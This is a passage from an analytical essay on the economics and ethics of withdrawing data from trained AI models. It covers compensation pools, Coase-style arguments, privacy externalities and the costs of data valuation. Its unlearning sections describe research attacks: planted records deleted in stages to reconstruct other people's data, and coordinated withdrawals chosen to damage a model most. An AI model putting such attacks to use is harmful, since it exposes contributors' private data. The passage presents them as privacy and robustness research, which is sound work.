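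The sellers in the economic model produce new data, as annotators do, and they can stop. An author whose books are already in an AI model can't stop contributing unless the developer actually removes them on request. A pool whose members can't leave could therefore underpay them for years without losing any data. If members can leave, those with other buyers for their work are the most likely to do so, and a pool that paid a low flat rate would gradually lose its best data.

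### Payment without measurement

The Anthropic settlement pays the same for every book, regardless of how much each one would have added to a model. Equal payments avoid the need to measure each book's contribution, which current methods do not do very well. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared a fast way of valuing training examples with the slower method of retraining the model. The two methods' rankings of the examples had a correlation of 0.54 on one task and 0.42 on another, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A pool that based payments on such estimates would often pay more to people whose data contributed less.

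Paying people for their data can also change how a platform treats them. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform with two creators, one better than the other. Customers can buy the creators' work or have the platform's AI, trained on that work, make something to order. Without payment for training data, the platform has to keep the price of creators' work low enough for the weaker creator to make some sales, because otherwise she leaves and takes her data with her. If the platform has to share its AI income with both creators, she stays even when she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work, and all of her customers switch to the AI, although it is no better or cheaper than before.

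Both creators earn more this way and the total benefit rises, but customers are worse off. Equal shares keep the weaker creator in the pool even if her data adds little to the AI. If the platform instead weights the shares by what each creator's data adds, her share may not cover her costs, in which case she leaves. To keep some people's data, a pool may therefore have to pay them more than the data adds.

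### Who runs the pool

Suppose again that A, B and C are broadcasters who own the speech model, now as a cooperative with an income of 110. If each has one vote, A and B can outvote C. If votes are proportional to Shapley values, A and B have 76% of them. Either way, they could vote themselves 50 each and leave C with 10.

C is protected by the right to leave. C's recordings are worth 20 alone, so C would leave if offered less. A and B would then have 80 to share, or 40 each, so they do better by giving C anything up to 30. If the cooperative also decided by majority vote who may withdraw, A and B could offer C too little and then vote to stop C from leaving. That is a strong reason to pool the money but leave each member free to go, as MIDATA does with its members' records.

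Large members also tend to have more say. In GEMA, only members who have earned enough royalties have full voting rights, and the rest elect delegates. For years VG Wort, the German society for writers, passed a fixed share of its income, up to half, to publishers. The author Martin Vogel sued, and in 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that the society had no right to do this.

Courts can check such arrangements, but they generally look at whether a deal is fair to the whole group. Pawlak (2026) reports in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* that the judge in the Anthropic case found the settlement treated authors equitably and overruled all 53 objections. Authors who disliked the terms could have opted out and sued separately, but few individuals can afford to sue.

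A pool also needs a way to cover people who never joined it. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books, many of them duplicates, but the settlement covered only works with a timely American copyright registration, which excluded many foreign and self-published authors. The Nordic countries address this problem for copyright through extended collective licensing, which lets a society that represents enough of the owners in a field license everyone's work. The society has to pay non-members and let them opt out. This would not work for voices or medical records, because a society can't consent to the use of personal data on behalf of people who have never heard of it.

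A pool that covers non-members will also collect money for people it never finds. Societies often share unclaimed royalties among their members, and the largest members gain most. The pool could instead spend its unclaimed money on people like the ten minority-dialect users, by buying new recordings or paying them directly when a withdrawal makes their model worse.

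## Whether a withdrawal harms other people or only ends a benefit

Someone who wants C to pay a removal fee thinks that C's departure harms the users of the speech model, while someone who wants the users to pay C thinks that C merely stops helping them. Both agree that the users lose 30 a year.

### Harm in both directions

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the example of a confectioner whose machinery shakes the room where a doctor works. Stopping the machinery would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner. Since one of them loses either way, Coase thought economists should ask which loss is more serious, not which party caused the harm, as economists in Pigou's tradition had. On this view, C harms the users by leaving, and the users harm C if they keep C's voice in the model.

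He then argued that the legal rule often doesn't change what people do. A cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a farmer's land and eat $3 worth of crops a year if there are two and $6 worth if there are three. If the cattle-raiser is liable, the third animal costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to do without it, so he gives up that money by keeping it. Under either rule, he keeps the third animal only if it earns him more than $3. The removal fee and the retention payment are these two rules applied to C, so both led C to the same decisions.

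### Why bargaining is not free

Coase himself called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find out whom to deal with, explain their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. The users of the speech model don't know who C is, and the developer may not be allowed to tell them. Nobody outside the company can check whether the recordings are still in the model.

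If erasure is worth 25 to C, a deal that keeps the recordings in creates a gain of only 5. Split among 100 users, that is 0.05 each, which is worth less than the time it takes to read an email about the deal. The ten minority-dialect users could try to arrange the deal without the others, but erasure would lose them only 24 in total, so they can't offer C the 25 needed.

When people can't bargain, the starting rule determines what happens.

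| What erasure is worth to C | C may leave freely | C needs the users' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | C leaves, overall loss of 5 | C stays, no loss |
| 40 | C leaves, no loss | C stays, overall loss of 10 |

Letting C leave freely can waste at most 30, because that is all the users have to lose. Requiring the users' agreement could waste far more if C were in danger and couldn't get out in time. This argument favours free withdrawal for a speech app, but it is weaker for a model that doctors use to diagnose a rare disease, where the users could have as much at stake as the person leaving.

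A fixed offer avoids haggling, and Han and colleagues show that a developer can make one without knowing what each contributor wants. But that only covers dealings between the developer and the contributors. Coase described two other ways to avoid haggling. One organisation can hold everyone's rights and decide, as a cooperative of contributors and users would, or the government can set the rule, as it does with the right to erasure.

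### What the users were entitled to

A patient who needs a kidney loses a great deal when a stranger declines to donate one, but few people would say that the stranger harmed the patient, because the patient had no claim to the kidney. Coase's argument compares the sizes of losses and leaves out what anyone was entitled to. Whether C's departure harms the users depends on what they could rightly expect.

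The minority-dialect users might be entitled only to what they would have had if C had never contributed. The model is worth 0.2 to each of them without C's recordings, and they still have that after C leaves. On this baseline, C has only ended a benefit and owes nothing. The engineering standard for removal uses the same baseline, since its target is the model the developer would have built without the withdrawn data. The baseline also avoids the odd result that C, who helped for three years, owes 30 while a speaker who never helped anyone owes nothing.

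However, removing C's data may leave the users worse off than if C had never volunteered, because the developer might otherwise have kept looking and found another speaker of the dialect. In that case C has done more than end a benefit, though C could hardly have known it.

Alternatively, the users might be entitled to the model as it now stands, which would make any decline a harm. That entitlement would oblige people to continue any benefit they had started to provide. English law has a similar rule for footpaths. If the public openly crosses someone's land for twenty years, the path can become a right of way, unless the owner has made clear that it isn't one, for example by putting up a notice. The comparison helps C, because a contributor whose consent is revocable by law has in effect given notice from the start.

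The most convincing baseline for judging harm is what people promised when the developer collected the data. A radio station that licensed its archive for five years and withdraws it after two has broken a promise and can fairly be asked to pay. An individual with a legal right to withdraw consent has made no lasting promise. If the developer promised users a service that understands their dialect, their complaint is against the developer.

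Withdrawal promises can also be vague about models. UK Biobank's information leaflet told volunteers that they could withdraw, but that their data could not be removed from analyses already done. A researcher could argue that a trained model is a finished analysis, and a volunteer could answer that a model still in daily use is not. Organisations that collect data now could settle this by stating in one sentence whether withdrawal covers trained models.

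### Taking back help that already works

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, discusses a similar question about life and death. He holds that removing help counts as killing if the help was already complete and would have continued to work by itself, as in his example of a worker who seals a leaking pipe of poison and comes back a year later to take the seal off. If the help still needed further effort from the person giving it, stopping counts as letting die, as when a boy who is holding back a flood with his finger in a dike eventually goes home.

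C looks more like the worker. Training is over, the model runs without any effort from C, and the ten users would keep their benefit if C did nothing. By this test, C's withdrawal harms them.

But the worker seems so clearly wrong to remove the seal partly because leaving it in place is no burden to him. C's recordings expose C for as long as they stay in the model, so C bears a continuing burden, as the boy does, though without any effort. If the seal were slowly poisoning the worker, most people would let him remove it but expect him to warn the town first. So even if C's departure is a harm in McMahan's sense, it may be justified, and C may owe a warning rather than money.

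### People who have come to depend on the model

Even on the baseline most favourable to C, people can lose out if they have changed their lives because of the model. Suppose that each of the ten minority-dialect users gave up a place with a human typing service, worth 1 a year, when the speech model arrived, and can't get it back.

| | Yearly worth to each of the ten |
|---|---|
| If C had never contributed (typing service) | 1 |
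| With C's recordings in the model | 2.6 |
| After C leaves | 0.2 |

Each remaining user loses 2.4 compared with today, but only 0.8 compared with a world in which C never contributed. The group loses 24 in total, of which 16 is a benefit that has ended and 8 is damage from relying on it. Contract lawyers have drawn this distinction since Lon Fuller and William Perdue wrote about it in 1936. A court that protects expectations would award each user 2.4, and a court that protects only reliance would award 0.8.

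Reliance can be much more serious in medicine. Second Sight, an American company, made a retinal implant that gave some blind people a limited form of sight. It stopped supporting the device around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete implants in their eyes. They were not back where they started, because they had undergone surgery. Suppose a hospital sent its specialists elsewhere because a model could read the scans. If contributors then withdrew and the model stopped working for their disease, the hospital's patients would be in a similar position.

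Still, it is hard to hold contributors responsible for this. C didn't advise anyone to give up a typing service, and a patient who withdraws a scan doesn't know how the hospital has arranged its staff. The developer and the hospital do know that the law lets contributors leave. They can warn people who depend on the model and keep an alternative available, so they should bear the 8.

### When one person's data reveals another's

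The discussion so far has covered only withdrawals that leave other people worse off. Economists who study personal data usually worry that people share too much and harm others by doing so. If they are right, a withdrawal can also help people who had no say in it.

In *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019) mention a study in which MIT students found they could predict whether a man was gay from the sexuality of his friends on a social network. His friends' disclosures could expose him even if he had disclosed nothing himself. Choi and colleagues show that when one person's data reveals information about others, a monopoly platform collects too much sensitive data even if every user understands the consequences perfectly, because each person still ignores the effect on others.

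Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, explain the mechanism with two people, here called Ana and Ben. A platform would pay up to 1 to know everything about either of them. Ana values her privacy at 0.5, so she sells her data, while Ben values his at 3 and does not. But if the correlation between their data is 0.9, Ana's data removes 0.9², or 81 percent, of the platform's uncertainty about Ben.

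| | Ana sells for 0.5 | Nobody sells |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1 + 0.81 − 0.5 = 1.31 | 0 |
| Ana | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| Ben | −3 × 0.81 = −2.43 | 0 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0 |

Ben loses 2.43 in a deal he took no part in. If Ana later withdrew her data and the platform really removed its influence, Ben would recover the full 2.43 and the total would rise by 1.12, so a fee for withdrawing would be the wrong policy here.

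The same mechanism lowers the price of data. Suppose Ben valued his privacy at only 0.8. Once Ana has sold, he has 19 percent of it left to protect and will sell for about 0.15. Once Ben has sold, Ana also has only 19 percent left to protect and will accept about 0.10. The platform pays 0.25 in total for data they would have sold separately for 1.30. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the sales are efficient, since the platform values the data more than Ana and Ben do, but the platform takes nearly all the gain. Low prices for data therefore don't show that people care little about privacy.

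A single withdrawal may do little for anyone else, however. If Ana and a third person have both sold their data, and they and Ben are all equally similar to one another, the platform knows 85 percent of what there is to know about Ben. If only Ana withdraws, it still knows 81 percent. The same is true of A and B in the speech model, where one departure changes much less than two.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest having an intermediary transform each person's data before the platform sees it, so that the platform can't use it to learn about anyone else. That could work for a platform that only wants to predict what each person will buy, but it would defeat the purpose of the speech model, which recognizes the speech of the ten minority-dialect users because it is like C's.

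The similarity that makes C's recordings useful can also make them dangerous. Since 2017 Germany's migration office has used software that analyses asylum seekers' speech to estimate where they come from. If the developer sold its model for a similar purpose, C's recordings would help an authority identify other speakers of the dialect. If each of the ten would pay 1 a year to avoid that, C's departure would cost all the users together 20 instead of 30, and C ought to leave if erasure is worth 25 to C. If they would pay 3 each, the ten would be better off if C left.

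### Why the sign depends on the use

In *The Economics of Social Data* (2021), Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan say that it is not clear in advance whether one person's data will help or harm others, or by how much. Drivers who share their location help other drivers avoid traffic. Shoppers who share their purchases help similar shoppers find things they like, but also help the seller work out how much those shoppers will pay. If shoppers already know their own tastes well, they learn little from one another while the seller learns a lot, so sharing hurts them overall.

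The effect can also differ between similar people. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, studies an insurer that can charge either 3 or 1 for a policy. Some customers value it at 3 and the rest at 1. A sale at 1 is certain, so the insurer earns more on average by charging 3 only if the chance that a customer will pay it is above one in three. If someone else's record raises the insurer's estimate of that chance from 30 to 40 percent, the customer is offered the policy at 3 instead of 1. For another customer, a record might lower the estimate from 40 to 30 percent and bring the price down to 1.

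Removing the record would reverse both changes, helping the customer who lost the discount and hurting the one who gained it. Sun prefers to let each customer veto the use of other people's records in setting that customer's own price. Unlike a removal fee or the right to erasure, this gives the choice to the person who bears the effect.

Insurance can work differently again when customers change their behaviour. *Data and Incentives* (Liang and Madsen, 2020) considers two drivers, Alice and Bob, whose insurer learns that they both enjoy extreme sports. The insurer can then use Alice's accidents to help judge Bob's risk, so Bob's own record matters less and he has less reason to drive carefully. This is easier for Bob but bad for other road users. If the two drivers instead share an icy road, the insurer can use Alice's record to allow for the ice. Bob's record then becomes more informative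 about Bob, and he has to drive more carefully. Alice's withdrawal would leave Bob worse off in the first situation and spare him some effort in the second.

A sensible removal fee for a shared model has to account for what the model reveals about people and what its owners do with that knowledge, as well as for accuracy. A developer has little reason to count these other effects, since doing so would lower the fee.

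### What happened to the people who stayed

The best evidence on how one person's privacy choice affects others comes from travel websites. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses records from a company that tracks visitors to these sites and places advertisements on them. It compares sites in Italy, Britain, France, Germany and Spain with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia between April and July 2018. The GDPR took effect that May, and its consent rules let visitors in Europe refuse tracking.

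The number of cookies, the small files that identify a browser, fell by about 12.5 percent on the European sites relative to the others. The people who remained became easier to track. The share of cookies that the company saw again four weeks later was about 6 percent before the change and rose by half a percentage point, a relative increase of roughly 8 percent.

Aridor and colleagues think this happened partly because some people had previously protected themselves by deleting their cookies. Someone who does this after every visit looks like a new person each time. Suppose 90 ordinary visitors share a site with 10 people who each visit five times and delete their cookies every time. The company sees 140 apparent visitors, and 50 of them never return. If 45 of the ordinary visitors return, the company sees 32 percent of the cookies again. When the ten refuse tracking, their false identities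 disappear and the figure rises to 50 percent. Trusting, regular customers may also have been more willing to consent, which would have a similar effect.

Advertisers then bid more for the remaining visitors, which made up for some of the lost income. Revenue still appeared to fall, but not by enough to rule out chance. The effect on the remaining visitors depends on how companies use the better data. Aridor and colleagues think it was mostly positive while companies used the data to show more relevant advertisements, but would turn negative if they used it to charge people more.

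The study measured refusals to be tracked in future, not removal from a trained model, so it doesn't show how much a removal affects others. The researchers couldn't see who had opted out, and some sites ignored the new rules. The mechanism also depends on a peculiarity of cookies, whereas C's recordings were never noise that hid other speakers. But the result shows that privacy choices can make other people more visible, which the theories about sharing too much had not covered.

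### When removal exposes other people's data

Removing a person's data exactly can leak information about them. Suppose a clinic reports that its patients smoke a total of 500 cigarettes a day. Alice asks the clinic to delete her record, and it publishes the correct new total, 488. Anyone who saw both totals knows that Alice smokes 12 a day. The clinic removed her data completely, as retraining a model without it would, but the update revealed what she smokes. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows that attackers can also recover a deleted person's data from simple prediction models in this way.

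*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting one person's data can also expose someone who stayed. Suppose a clinic has five patients, aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and publishes their median age, 50. The oldest patient leaves, and the clinic publishes the new median, using the lower of the two middle values, 40. The public now knows that the clinic has a 40-year-old patient, who had not chosen to withdraw.

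The leak in this example could come from publishing a median, which always reveals somebody's value. To rule that out, Cohen and colleagues constructed a task that a clinic can perform safely as long as nobody leaves. Safely here means with differential privacy, so the published result must be nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is included. They prove that an attacker who controls a few of the records and deletes them one at a time can reconstruct almost all the others. The attack works against every method that reproduces the result of retraining. The number of records the attacker needs must grow with the size of the dataset, but it can grow as slowly as one likes.

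The attack relies on blank records that the attacker has planted. The clinic answers questions from a fixed list about the real records, and a rough count of the blanks determines which questions come next. Because the count is rough, no single record decides the questions, which helps keep the task safe as long as nobody withdraws. But each time the attacker deletes a few more blanks, the clinic has to answer new questions. Each set of answers is approximate and reveals very little about anyone. After enough sets, the attacker can combine them, much as one solves simultaneous equations, and work out nearly every real record.

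Ordinary models don't use a count of blank records to determine which question to answer, so the proof doesn't show that someone could extract a speech model's training data this way. The attacker also has to see a new result after every few deletions, and a developer who handles withdrawals in yearly batches releases far fewer results. The proof does establish that matching the retrained model, the usual standard for removal, provides no general protection for the people who stay.

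If the attacker had never joined, the clinic would have published one safe result and the other patients would have kept their privacy. Those patients are worse off than under that baseline, so the withdrawal did more than end a benefit.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard called undeleted-safe. Under it, an observer who sees every result after every deletion should learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first result and the deleted records already reveal. Totals pass this test, because anyone who knows the first total, 500, and Alice's 12 can work out 488 without seeing the new total. The median fails it, because the first median and the departing patient's age don't reveal that another patient is 40.

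To meet the standard, a clinic could add random noise to the first total and then subtract each deleted value exactly. Adding noise once protects everyone who stays, however many people leave. It does not protect Alice, because an observer can still find her value by subtraction. Cohen and colleagues accept this because she can weigh the risk before she asks for deletion, which assumes that somebody tells her about it.

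To protect both groups, Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, require exact unlearning and also require the whole series of published results to be differentially private. They show that for totals, counts by category and some ways of grouping similar records, adding exact unlearning to differential privacy causes essentially no further loss of accuracy. But for counting how many different values a dataset contains, any method that meets both requirements has to be inaccurate even in easy cases, where a method that only protects privacy could do much better.

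Adding noise protects the people who stay but makes results less accurate for every user. The developer decides what to publish, how often and with how much noise, and a departing contributor knows none of this. If one person's data leaks because another person left, the developer should be responsible, not the person who left.

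## How large the losses are, and whether they can be traced to one person

Every calculation so far has started from a known figure, such as the 30 that users of the speech model lose when C leaves. A real developer doesn't have these figures, and has to find out how much worse the model became and whose departure made it worse before anyone can match a fee or a payment to the loss.

### Why most removals change little

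A large dataset usually contains many examples of the same thing, so a model can still learn it from the others when one is removed. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) illustrates this with a simple classifier that uses a straight line to separate 35 points into two classes. Most points have a leave-one-out value of zero, because the line depends only on the few points closest to it. Removing any one of a handful of other points would make the classifier worse, and removing either of two more would improve it.

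Cianfarani and Cohen build a small theory on the same idea. Every question put to the model belongs to one of several kinds, and each kind has a single correct yes-or-no answer. The training data holds a random number of examples of each kind. One example is enough to learn the answer, so the best possible model remembers the answers for the kinds it has seen and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. Its error rate is therefore

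½ × the share of questions that belong to kinds missing from the data.

Suppose 4 percent of questions concern one rare disease. The error rate stays the same as patients with that disease withdraw their data, then rises by 2 percentage points when the last of them leaves.

Random withdrawals rarely remove every example of something common. If each contributor independently has a one-in-ten chance of leaving, a kind of data with only one example has a 10 percent chance of disappearing. With three examples from different contributors, the chance is one in a thousand, and with ten it is one in ten billion.

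Real losses are less abrupt, because two examples of the same kind are rarely identical and the model learns a little from each. In the speech model, users lose 20 when A leaves even though B's recordings cover the same dialect. But the theory explains why the average loss from random removals poorly predicts the loss from removing every example of one kind.

### When people leave together

Cianfarani and Cohen then ask how much damage people could do if they chose their withdrawals to hurt the model as much as possible. Hardly anyone leaves for that reason, so the answer is a worst case. With a limited number of withdrawals, people would do the most damage by removing every example of certain kinds, choosing those that come up often in questions but have few examples in the data.

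That plan requires knowing what is in the dataset. Suppose there are two kinds of questions, equally common, and a dataset with about 5,000 examples of each, though the exact counts vary by chance. If 5,000 people may withdraw, they can remove every example of a kind only if it has 5,000 or fewer. A group that can see the whole dataset targets the smaller kind and succeeds about three times in four, failing only when both kinds have more than 5,000 examples. People who decide separately can't tell which kind is smaller, so they succeed about half the time. Removing one kind raises the error rate by 25 points, so the average increase is 18.75 points with coordination and 12.5 without.

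In the worst case, people who coordinate their withdrawals can do at least 1.5 times as much damage as people who act separately. In other cases coordination makes no difference, and nobody has proved how large the advantage can get. People who act separately can also do more damage if they see how the model changes after each withdrawal, though the proven advantage is only about 6 percent. A group that already knows the whole dataset learns nothing useful from watching these changes, provided the developer retrains the model properly each time.

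The experiments used a standard image classifier trained on 25,000 small photographs in ten categories. The researchers withdrew 9,000 of them, a thousand at a time, and retrained the classifier after each batch.

| How they chose the photographs | Accuracy at the end (percent) |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2 |
| Highest Shapley values, ranked once at the start | 81.6 |
| Highest Shapley values, ranked again as photographs left | 62.7 |

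Removing over a third of the data at random lowered the model's score by only about five points. Removing photographs according to a single ranking by Shapley value did little more harm. Updating the ranking after each round of removals lowered the score by more than twenty additional points, probably because a photograph matters more once similar ones are gone.

Cianfarani and Cohen also simulated people leaving for more ordinary reasons, either because the model is confidently right about them or because an attacker could easily tell that their data was in the training set. In both cases, the results were close to those of random withdrawals. The large losses came only from a strategy that needs the full dataset and new calculations after every round, which no real group of contributors has. The study also covers only one type of model and one dataset, uses a simpler stand-in model to estimate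 the Shapley values, and assumes that the developer doesn't try to replace what it loses.

When the researchers used an approximate unlearning method called SCRUB instead of retraining, ranking the photographs once caused no loss of accuracy after 9,000 withdrawals. A model that beats its retrained counterpart, as this one did, may still retain some influence from the withdrawn data.

The speech model shows why damage is hard to assign when several people leave. If two contributors leave, the loss is largest, at 90, when they are A and B. Ranking contributors by leave-one-out value would not identify this pair, because it puts C first, and the loss is 50 when C leaves with either of the others. The top two contributors by Shapley value are A and B.

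Fees set for each person separately undercharge the pair when both leave, just as leave-one-out payments can be too small to keep either of them. If the developer quotes A and B a fee of 20 each and erasure is worth 25 to each of them, both pay and leave, for an overall loss of 40, whereas a single departure would have produced an overall gain of 5.

The developer could instead charge 20 to whoever asks first and 70 to the other. One of them would leave and the other would stay, which is the best outcome, but someone who asked a day later would face a fee three and a half times as high. Charging each of them 45 would treat them equally, but both would then stay and the possible gain of 5 would be lost.

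### What large-scale opt-outs cost

The closest thing to a mass withdrawal from language models has come from websites. Many sites now turn away AI companies using robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages they may collect. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measures the effect on performance by training language models with and without the text of sites that have opted out. The difference, which the paper calls the data compliance gap, is an estimate of unavoidable loss, because full retraining would also produce a model that never had the text.

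The gap between models trained with and without the opted-out data was not significant for general knowledge, and the researchers recommend that developers respect the opt-outs. In specialised areas such as biomedical research, excluding major publishers lowered performance. That fits the theory, since a few publishers hold much of the specialised text, while thousands of sites cover everyday subjects and can replace one another. The models were small enough for a university to train, and the researchers leave open whether the gap would grow with larger models or more opt-outs.

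*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model from a Swiss public project, describes how the team checked which sites were blocking AI crawlers and removed their pages from text that others had collected earlier. The filter took out more English text than text in other languages. But English also has the most text left, so losing many words of English can do less harm than losing fewer words of a language with little text. Among the ten minority-dialect users, a single departure removes everything the model had on their dialect.

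Website opt-outs are an imperfect guide to personal withdrawals. The owner of a discussion site can opt out for everyone who posted there, including people who would rather stay in, and a poster who wants to leave can do nothing if the owner does not act.

### The loss that unlearning adds

The opt-out studies leave out avoidable loss because they train each model from scratch. Such loss arises, for example, from the most common unlearning method for language models, in which the developer reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to increase the error on the withdrawn text.

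Nothing in this procedure limits the damage to the withdrawn text, and pushed far enough it ruins the whole model. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Losing is for Cherishing*, therefore add two restraints. Their method looks for the parameters that make the following total as small as possible:

−(error on the withdrawn text) + λ₁ × (distance from the original parameters)² + λ₂ × (change in the model's output on other text).

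The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the method keeps the model close to the original. If they are too low, the model loses information it should have kept. If they are too high, the model hardly changes and the withdrawn text stays in it.

After unlearning, models lost about ten points of accuracy on the material that stayed in Orsingher and colleagues' test with fictitious people, and twenty in Keating and colleagues' test with books. Most of this loss is probably avoidable, because a retrained model would still have learned directly from that material. The 2024 benchmark MUSE also found that unlearning methods often weaken a language model's general abilities and work poorly when requests come one after another.

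Separating the two kinds of loss requires a retrained model for comparison. If the developer of the speech model uses the low-compute method when C leaves, the model's worth falls from 110 to 75. The developer would have to retrain the model to learn that 30 of the drop was unavoidable and that its own method caused the other 5. If it never retrains, it could charge C for all 35.

For the largest language models, nobody trains that comparison model, because the purpose of unlearning is to avoid that expense. A regulator could ask for the comparison on a smaller model built the same way, which is the approach used in the study of web opt-outs. The result would be an estimate, because avoidable loss may not stay in proportion as models grow.

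### Removing valuable data more gently

He and colleagues propose a way to reduce avoidable loss. They use the one-step method of approximate unlearning but scale its change to the parameters by the value of the data. Withdrawn examples that were harming the model get a weight of 1, so the method removes them fully. Examples with no effect get a weight of 0, and useful ones get a reduced weight that depends on their value. The developer then adds the usual random noise and recalculates the value of the remaining data before the next request.

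In their experiments, this predicted better than ordinary unlearning and also better than retraining. The advantage over retraining is a concern because the method leaves some of the withdrawn data's influence in the model. If full removal would move a parameter from 5 to 4, a weight of one half moves it only to 4.5. The method removes the least influence from the data that the model relies on most, so it would remove the least from C's recordings. The noise may hide the remaining influence from an observer, but users would still benefit from recordings that C had withdrawn.

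Duplicates cause a further problem if the developer uses leave-one-out values, one of the paper's three ways of estimating value. Two copies of the same recording each have a value of zero, so if both owners withdraw in the same round, both copies get a weight of 0. The method then does not remove their combined influence unless the final check catches it.

The method is easier to defend for data that makes no difference or does harm. If a developer knows that a withdrawn record never affected the model, it can avoid a disruptive update, and users lose nothing. But this requires someone to know the value of each record first.

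### Training a model for every group

Calculating exact Shapley values requires knowing what the model would be worth with each possible group of contributors. With three contributors, the developer would have to train six models besides the one it already has. At up to 15 each, these could cost as much as 90 to train, in order to divide a yearly value of 110.

Each additional contributor doubles the number of groups, so with 20 contributors there are 1,048,575 models to train. Training the public base model in FlexOlmo took 512 processors three days. If each model took that long, the same machines would need about 8,600 years.

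The developer can reduce the work by sampling. It draws a random order of contributors, adds their data to the training set one contributor at a time, and records how much each one adds to the model's worth. It then repeats this with other random orders and averages the results. In the speech model, A adds between 20 and 70 depending on who has already joined. After 100 orders, the estimate of A's share would typically miss the true 41.67 by about 2.2. Cutting the error to a tenth would take 10,000 orders.

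Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, give the general rule. With N contributors and a tolerated overall error of ε, sampling orders requires training roughly

(N² / ε²) × log N

models. Ten times as many contributors need over a hundred times as many models. Each model in this procedure says something about two contributors at most, the one who has just joined and the one who joins next.

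An alternative called group testing trains models on random groups of contributors and uses each model to compare everyone inside the group with everyone outside it. The number of models needed grows only slightly faster than N. But a group that contains both or neither of two people doesn't help measure the difference between them, and most groups are like this when there are many contributors. Wang and Jia report that in practice group testing has not been noticeably more accurate than sampling orders. With either method, a developer with a million contributors would have to train at least millions of models.

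### Luck in training

Even unlimited computing power would not remove the randomness of training, so part of any difference between a model trained with C's data and one trained without it is due to chance.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how large that part is. Researchers who estimate the influence of training data usually check their methods by training many models on random portions of a dataset and comparing the models' outputs with the predictions. The paper compares how much the outputs vary because of luck with how much they vary because of the choice of data. If the ratio of these two variances is λ and researchers average R training runs for each portion of data, then even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only

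1 / √(1 + λ/R).

| Task | λ | Best possible correlation, one run | Best possible correlation, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

For the photographs, luck accounts for more than three times as much of the variation as the data does. The two language tasks are much less noisy. The paper's remedy is to train on each portion of data twice, estimate the noise from the difference between the two runs, and correct for it. This matched the usual five-run test with two to five times fewer training runs.

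The correction grades an estimation method more fairly on average, across many questions and many portions of data, but it does not make any single person's figure more precise. Leaving out one person also changes a model far less than leaving out a large portion of the data, while the randomness in training stays the same. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, put the number of training runs needed to check just 50 single removals on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, at 2,550. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) concludes that a method that agrees closely with leave-one-out retraining is not necessarily better, because the results of retraining are partly random.

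### Estimates from a single training run

Because training many models is impractical, researchers have looked for ways to calculate contributions while training just one. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) divide the credit for each training step among the training examples and add up the results.

At each step, every example in the batch pushes the parameters in some direction. Some of those pushes also reduce the model's error on a test text that the developer has chosen, and others increase it. To a first approximation, the credit an example earns in one step is

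learning rate × (slope of the error on the example · slope of the error on the test text),

where the learning rate sets the size of the step. The dot means multiplying the two slopes parameter by parameter and adding up the products. Take a model with two parameters and a learning rate of 0.1. If the slopes are (2, 1) for A's recording and (1, 2) for the test recording, A earns 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 2), or 0.4. If C's slopes are (−1, 1), C earns 0.1.

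Computing the products adds almost no work, because training already produces the numbers they need. With the simple formula, GPT2-small trained at nearly its ordinary speed. A more exact version, which accounts for how examples in a batch affect one another, took about twice as long. The more exact version also handles copies better, because it splits part of the credit between them, while the simple formula gives someone who submits the same recording twice about twice the credit.

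The researchers tested the scores by removing every text with negative credit, about 16 percent of the collection, and training the model again. The retrained model reached the same error in around 25 percent fewer training steps, so the scores are informative. The researchers also found that a text can earn a good deal of credit for helping the model write about the same subject in completely different words. A payment scheme based only on copied passages would leave out this contribution.

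However, the calculation measures how far A's recordings moved the model in the training run that took place, not how much the model would lose without them. If A had never contributed, B's recordings would have changed the model more, and training would have followed a different path. Credit calculated from one run therefore can't show that the loss from A's departure is only 20, or that it would be 70 if B had already left.

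The credit also depends on when the developer uses the data. General web text earned credit early in training, while the model was learning basic language, and then lost it to more specialised text. A developer that paid by this method could change people's income by reordering the data. The developer also has to choose the test text before training starts. If it left a group out of that text, it could not later work out how much a contributor's data had helped that group unless it had saved copies of the model during training.

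The value assigned to a person's data also depends on the training procedure. The formula assumes the simplest procedure, which takes a step in proportion to the slope. Most language models use one called Adam, which rescales each step according to the steps before it. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, valued the same data under both procedures by repeated retraining and found almost no correlation (about 0.06). Some of that disagreement may be noise, since values from repeated retraining are unstable. Still, two developers who train the same type of model on the same books with different procedures could owe the authors quite different amounts.

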